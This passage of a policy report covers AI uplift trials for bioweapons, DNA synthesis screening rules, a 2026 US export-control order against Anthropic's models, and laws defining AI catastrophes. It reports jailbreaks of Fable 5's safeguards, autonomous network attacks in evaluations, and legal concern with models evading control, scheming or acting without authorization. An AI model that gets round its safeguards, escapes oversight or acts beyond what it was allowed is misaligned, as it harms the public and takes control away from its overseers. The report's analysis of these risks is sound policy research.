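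It is uncertain how far the result applies to a real attacker, who might find the work harder or easier than the trial's participants did. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project, none of which the trial required. But an attacker might be more skilled at using AI, might already be a biologist, and could use a newer model than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization whose founders later signed the June letter. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

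### A larger effect on the screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested some of the same models on work that people can do at a computer, and found a far larger effect. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight test sets, some of which took up to 13 hours. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four test sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had the internet but no AI. That comparison probably favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices did not get the most out of the models, which often did better alone.

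The two studies used overlapping sets of models, so better AI cannot explain why one found a fourfold gain and the other an uncertain 1.4-fold gain. The most likely explanation is that the tasks required different skills. AI helped much more with answering hard questions about a procedure than with carrying it out.

The most striking claim in the June letter is that AI systems outperform doctoral-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Zhang and colleagues mention such a test, in which the leading model beat 94 percent of expert virologists. The test measured how well models answer questions, and Hong's trial is a reason to give the result less weight when judging what a beginner can make.

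Trials with novices, such as undergraduates, cannot measure how much more dangerous AI might make an expert. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the host, Deanna Lee, describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, which infect bacteria and not people. Such models would presumably be most useful to trained biologists.

### Thresholds inside the companies

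AI companies tightened their safeguards before either study came out. Under its safety policy, Anthropic moves a model to a higher level of protection when the model's abilities reach a stated threshold. In biology, a model reached the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with novices on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in acquiring bioweapons, and that the company considered this when it placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

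Anthropic announced that decision in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI gave a similar reason in July 2025 when it put stronger biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer.

A company that follows this rule needs evidence of safety before it can relax its precautions, and an ambiguous trial does not provide it. With an interval that reaches 2.62, Anthropic could not rule out significant help unless it had decided beforehand that a 2.6-fold increase was insignificant. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have no consensus on how much uplift to a novice is meaningful. Companies therefore have to judge this for themselves, about their own products.

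### Screening orders for DNA

Governments have concentrated on another point in the process, the purchase of synthetic DNA. Laboratories routinely order it online by sending a genetic sequence to a company that makes and ships the molecule. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Someone with an explanation or design from an AI model still has to obtain the material, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and physical capability.

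DNA synthesis screening is much older than the warnings about AI. The leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards. A year later, the US health department recommended baseline standards, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

Concern about AI brought new support for an older idea, screening orders for dangerous genetic sequences. In his October 2023 executive order, Biden addressed screening and directed the Department of Homeland Security to lead stress tests of it. In April 2024 the Office of Rep. Julia Brownley (2024) published a letter that called for regular exercises in which outsiders try to order dangerous sequences. The letter cited a report on AI and biological weapons. The White House science office issued a screening framework that year,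 but it applied only to recipients of federal research money and relied heavily on suppliers to vouch for themselves. EBRC (2025) treats the framework and 2023 health department guidance as sources for the official definition of a dangerous sequence.

In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace it. That order was mainly about risky research on pathogens, not AI, and the officials missed their August deadline by 15 months. On November 5, 2026, the White House finally issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

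- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a tool that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

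Biosecurity experts welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays their comments in Chinese from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford sees real progress in the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories.

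The largest gap is that companies and individuals without federal money can still use a supplier that screens nothing, and only Congress can close it nationally. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill on January 29, 2026, that would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, is his partner on it, and two House members, one from each party, have a narrower bill. Congress had passed neither by mid-November, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative was aiming for a merged version early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

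California legislators have proposed a law, AB 1864. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a signatory of the June letter credits California for acting but argues that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules. The same problem exists between countries, since about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to screen too.

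### How far each measure went

| Measure | Date and status | Step on the traction scale |
|---|---|---|
| Senators' response to Amodei | July 2023 | Speech |
| Biden's duty to report biological tests of AI models | October 2023; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Binding duty |
| Tests of AI models for biological risks by the British and US institutes | Under way since 2024; companies take part voluntarily | Testing |
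| Federal screening framework | 2024; the White House replaced it in November 2026 | Binding duty for federally funded buyers, with weak checks |
| Senate bill S. 3741 and House bill H.R. 10197 | 2026; pending in mid-November | Speech |
| National screening policy | November 5, 2026; full effect in October 2027 | Binding duty for federally funded buyers, with penalties |
| ASL-3 and similar company safeguards | Since May 2025 | Outside the scale, because no government acted |

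In the summer of 2026, the administration also issued a policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make microbes more harmful. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who campaigns against such work, calls the policy excellent. The policy does not count towards the narrow framing of AI, because it addresses risky virology.

The screening policy is harder to attribute to concerns about AI, which were one reason for it among several. Hopkins lists national security concerns in both parties, support from industry and biosecurity incidents as reasons screening gained momentum. The June signatories wrote that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The duty also falls on people who buy and sell DNA. The only binding duty on AI developers in the table is no longer in force, and no policy in the table reaches the top step.

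### Why policy could move before the evidence

Hong and colleagues published their trial on February 18, 2026. By then Biden's order had been issued and revoked, Anthropic had activated ASL-3, Trump had ordered a new screening policy, and Cotton had introduced his bill three weeks earlier, so laboratory evidence about uplift cannot have persuaded these officials to begin. The trial's ambiguous result did not delay anyone for long either, since the letter followed in June and the new policy in November.

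They could act without it because much of the groundwork already existed. The Biological Weapons Convention had banned biological weapons decades earlier, so nobody had to argue that they were unacceptable. The health department had written screening guidance, NIST had experience writing technical standards, and the FBI could receive reports of suspicious orders. The industry to regulate was also identifiable, and many of its largest firms wanted regulation because they already paid for screening and had to compete with firms that did not.

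Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) reply that uniform standards would help prevent it, and they stress how little screening costs. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Two of the three work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Any such figure must rest on a guess about how likely an attack is, but even if that guess were several times too high, screening would come close to paying for itself.

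The burden on AI companies is even lighter because, as ChinaTalk observes, it falls mainly on DNA suppliers and hardly affects AI development. This helps explain how rival AI executives could agree on the letter. It also makes their agreement weaker evidence of how seriously they take the danger, since they were recommending a precaution that others would carry out.

### The objection about likelier harms

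Some critics object that governments prepare for spectacular weapons and neglect more likely harms, which in AI policy would be bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Amodei's testimony gives this objection some support. He proposed that tests for weapons and other national security risks get "top priority" and added that tests "could also" cover bias, misinformation and privacy. Britain's institute later left work on bias to the rest of its department.

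Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Wain-Hobson notes that dangerous natural viruses are killing people now, while the potential of laboratory-made ones is unknown.

The usual reply is that a rare harm can matter more than a common one if it is large enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is as bad, on average, as a thousand certain deaths. Defenders can add that screening is cheap and does not reduce work on bias. Amodei also told the senators that Congress already had proposals on the short-term risks, so his warning was meant to address risks those proposals did not cover.

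This is a good argument for screening, but a weaker one for spending scarce staff and money on AI and biology in general. The trials have left unclear how much of the danger comes from AI, and NIST has taken on its new duties without a guaranteed budget. Gronvall's vaccines and hospitals would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone build a weapon. Screening has some of the same advantage, because it also works against an attacker who has never used a chatbot. Biological tests of AI models don't help against such an attacker, so the case for funding them depends much more on how much uplift the next models give.

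## Cyberattacks and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Researchers can test AI for cyberattacks more directly than for biological weapons. A cyberattack takes place on computers, so the model can carry it out itself, without a novice following its advice in a laboratory. Researchers build an imitation network, tell the model to attack it and record how far it gets.

Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with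 16 for the next best model.

That was in April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version was better on this network, but it also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

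Both networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with network access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

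The institute also estimates the longest cyber tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The exact pace is uncertain because the test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so its limit can't be determined from them.

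Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold for dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical threshold, it must also reduce them sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cyber if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

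OpenAI rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol no higher than High. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating on September 1. The Critical rating is a much stronger claim than the British results support for Mythos Preview, because it concerns well-protected systems, but it is OpenAI's judgement of its own product.

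### A restricted release in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but gave it only to selected organizations. The program, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (McCann, 2026) lists Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business among the partners. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* adds Cisco and JPMorgan Chase.

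Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts the cost of the initiative at more than $100 million. It also relays the skeptics' main objection, which is that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and no catastrophe followed when OpenAI released it. Two months later, Anthropic made a similar comparison with GPT-5.5 in its defense.

### From launch to shutdown and back

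On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the general public. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had filters that passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A method of getting around these safeguards, which researchers call a jailbreak, might therefore give the public access to the abilities of Mythos 5.

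Amazon's researchers reported one within days. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers anyone, including an Anthropic employee, who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

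Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also exempted the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change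 the list "at any time".

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He kept the power to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

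Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what it agreed to. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming work. It will give designated officials early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test both the models and their safeguards. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

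None of these published terms limits access by foreigners, although that was all the original order did. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concern about foreign access. Some terms may be secret. If not, the better filter suggests that officials were mainly worried about the jailbreak, and that nationality mattered mostly because export law gave them a quick way to act on it.

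### Competing accounts of the reasons

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the first letter. Lutnick gave no reasons in it. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the fullest case for the order in a post on X. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's.

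| Question | Officials and presidential advisers | Anthropic | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the order? | Sacks: a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak | A report by Amazon researchers | A China-linked group may have had access to Mythos |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | Sacks: it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models can do | |
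| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Sacks: yes, when asked to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it | No mention of such a request in its statements of June 12 and 30 | |
| Why did the controls end? | Lutnick: "significant progress", safeguards and commitments | A new filter and closer cooperation | Amodei left the talks to a co-founder, Tom Brown, which reduced friction |

Anthropic has published the most evidence about the jailbreak. It gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. In one case Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could produce that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the executives' open letter gives the result some outside support. Anthropic also says that testers at CAISI,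 the Commerce Department's own center, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The safeguards were weaker than this suggests. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, wrote on June 9 that his colleagues had got malicious answers from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes his post, in which he claimed "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with what Davies wrote. It also said that nobody had shown it a narrower jailbreak that led to a harmful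 result, which is hard to reconcile with his post unless the company judged the answers Davies described to be harmless.

The two sides also applied different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes control based on incremental risk from control based on capability. Under the incremental test, officials ask how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do. Anthropic's defense relies on this test, and it succeeds on the published evidence about Amazon's technique. Under the capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control even if rival models have it too. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this test too easily, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and proof that it is new may arrive too late.

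But if the government had applied the capability test consistently, it would have had to restrict GPT-5.5 as well. Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI did limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, though it was the only one threatened with prosecution.

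Of the proposed motives, concern about China has the weakest sources, but it would best explain why Lutnick restricted foreigners and cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. Hoefer traces the claim that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos to a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it. Semafor reported concern about a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

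### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls let the government require a license before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had sent such letters before, mainly to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

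He cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreigner.

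It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A person who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, while the model's weights stay where they are. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which Commerce treated as a service outside the export rules in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

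The government has two possible answers. The first is that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because someone can put a huge number of questions to the model and train another model on the replies, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that the rules on foreigners inside the United States exempt the compiled form of a program, even though experts can laboriously work back from it to the original code. The second answer is that a model's replies may themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, and he calls the legal framework plausible overall. But the second answer would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous replies, so it depends on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

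*The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street Institute, raises another, practical objection, arguing that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. This is convincing for a model whose weights anyone can download, but less convincing for Fable 5, which ran through Anthropic and which the company shut off worldwide by midnight.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Anthropic complied and objected mainly to the procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay days before the letter arrived, calling for outside experts to assess a model first and for protection against political favoritism. Anthropic has also drafted a bill.

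A company naturally prefers a slow procedure to a sudden shutdown, and no such statute existed when officials thought they had an emergency. But the argument is still strong, because another developer could read all three of Lutnick's letters and not know what kind of jailbreak would lead to an order against its own model.

### The order as a test of the theory

The June order ranks at the top of the traction scale, as an extraordinary measure. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, although the legal instrument was familiar and Anthropic could in principle have applied for a license. The order came ten days after Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI. Lutnick acted three days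 after the launch of Fable 5, while the national policy on DNA screening took 18 months from Trump's instruction to publication.

Securitization theory explains much of this. The speaker, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy, had standing, and he personally telephoned the Treasury Secretary, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by SiliconANGLE. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so officials had less reason to dismiss the warning as a rival's complaint. The audience that mattered was a handful of people in the administration, who could act without persuading Congress or the public. Anthropic had helped to prepare them by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

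Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's theory fits events after June 12 less well. They expected people to accept the justification for an exceptional action before it was taken, but most of the people affected by the order heard the justification afterwards, and many rejected it. Their objections may have helped to end the controls after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that several outlets explained the reversal this way, though no official has.

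Some observers thought the cyber threat was a pretext. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether he was seeing a legal campaign against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The request to OpenAI and the quick settlement are some evidence that the order was not purely a vendetta. Hostility may well have made officials readier to act, but they still cited a cyber threat to justify the order, presumably because they expected that justification to be accepted.

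The order protected only the United States and treated allies the same as adversaries. The British member of Parliament Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in his country had lost access overnight. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said the response should not discriminate against partners. When Lutnick relaxed the controls on June 26, American organizations got access first and foreign governments had to wait. He also excluded Anthropic's foreign employees, which risked shutting out some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

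The order would not help if a model escaped its developer's control. Such a model would be as dangerous with American users as with foreign ones, and the order let Anthropic keep serving Americans if it could identify them. It also did not forbid the company from training a more capable successor. Ball speculated that people worried about extinction might welcome the order anyway, because it could slow AI development. It may have done so slightly, but officials did not give that as a reason or mention humanity's survival.

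Cyber capability and loss of control are nevertheless closely connected. A model that can break into well-protected systems without human help is useful to attackers and harder to contain if it acts against its developer's wishes. OpenAI addressed both dangers as it prepared to release Astra, after a summer in which AI agents broke into real systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's additional safety work was meant to stop both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself.

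## Laws that define an AI catastrophe by deaths and damage

In June 2026 Lutnick stopped two models without saying what made a model dangerous enough to stop. Legislators who want a permanent rule have to define that in advance. In the United States, most recent attempts to do so use a harm threshold, the number of deaths or amount of damage at which an AI risk legally counts as catastrophic. California set its threshold in 2025 at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York adopted the same threshold, which also appears in a U.S. House bill and in a proposal that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026.

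The table compares seven texts. Unlike the others, the European Union's code of practice is voluntary. Signing it is one way for companies to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

| Text | Routes to harm | Harm threshold | Main duties | Who can stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a barely supervised model; comparable harms | Mass casualties or, for most routes, $500 million | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm; be able to shut the model down; outside audits | A court, at the state attorney general's request | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
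| SB 53, California | The same weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model; evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | No official under the act | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | As in SB 53, after amendment | As in SB 53; 100 people in the version legislators passed in 2025 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No official under the act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
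| SB 315, Illinois | On the California model | On the California model | The same disclosures, plus third-party audits | No official under the act | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU code of practice | The same weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | No number | Assess each risk and keep it at an acceptable level; report serious incidents | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Published in July 2025; open to signature |
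| FRONTIER Act, US House | The same weapons and cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model; evading control | As in SB 53 | Frameworks, audits and incident reports; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary | In committee since July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control | As in SB 53, and the risk must be imminent | Test models, publish the results, accept outside evaluation, report incidents | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Still a private draft in early November 2026 |

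The three state laws count as binding duties on the scale of policy traction. SB 1047, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft count only as speech, although they contain the strictest provisions of the American entries in the table.

### What the definitions share

Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control stand side by side in nearly every row, as they did in Biden's 2023 order. The wording is often the same too. The bill's text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

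- it gives help with a weapon that is not publicly available;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The House definition is California's with small changes. SB 53 covers "expert-level" help with weapons, while the House test is whether the help was available elsewhere, and the House list also includes cyber weapons. Both texts exclude information that anyone could find in a similar form without an AI model, which in effect makes uplift a legal test.

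No row in the table lists extinction as a route to catastrophe. Extinction would exceed the 50-death minimum in California's law, but the law also requires the harm to arise from "a single incident", which fits an explosion or a hacked power grid better than a gradual loss of human control over many years. The law counts only deaths, injuries and property damage, so a permanent loss of human control that caused none of these would not meet its threshold.

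The EU code comes closer to the extinction framing. It describes loss of control as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists power-seeking and self-replication among the possible sources. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and neither do some American legislators' proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government tests in 2025. The tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026 would go further and ban superintelligence.

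Anthropic is more direct about existential risk with investors than with legislators. Its share-sale prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, but press accounts of its draft bill mention no such category.

### What changed after the veto of SB 1047

To prevent catastrophes, SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a very large model, to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general sue violators.

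Legislators softened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, but the company still gave it only qualified support. Amodei wrote in a letter to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain of this (quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024).

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he agreed with its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules grounded in evidence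 about what AI systems can do. He asked a group of academics to develop a better approach.

Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around that group's report, which stressed transparency and independent checks. He presented the bill as carrying out the report's recommendations. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025 and contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the technical mandates of the year before. The company said the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did.

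In SB 53, Wiener kept SB 1047's threshold, so the law applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's main written complaint about SB 1047 therefore applies at least as much to SB 53, which he signed. Wiener did change what companies must do. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. They must follow the framework they publish, though they largely decide what goes into it.

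The definition of catastrophe changed too. "Mass casualties" became more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is easier to apply, and the damage threshold doubled to $1 billion. Wiener also named loss of control more clearly by adding "evading control" as a separate route to catastrophe, although the same bill removed the duty to prevent it.

Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that companies opposed even the milder version as the first step towards heavier regulation, and quoted an analyst for a technology trade group who said that it "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That description is broadly accurate, but a law that penalized only tangible harm would take effect after a catastrophe, so it would be little improvement for people worried about one.

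New York also weakened its bill before enacting it. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and replaced much of the text with California's. Illinois then moved toward slightly stricter rules by adding third-party audits. Its House passed SB 315 unanimously, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, which infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements that the leading companies did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

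After SB 1047, American states agreed on how to describe an AI catastrophe but mostly avoided making anyone responsible for preventing one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that agreement on AI regulation is still imperfect, because seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would bring back the power to stop a model, this time at the federal level. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, after Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities had moved her to support the wider draft that the bill came from. Evidence about hacking therefore helped produce a bill that also covers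 models evading control.

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the procedure. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to prison.

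This would answer much of the criticism of Lutnick's letters. It would also become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had followed it.

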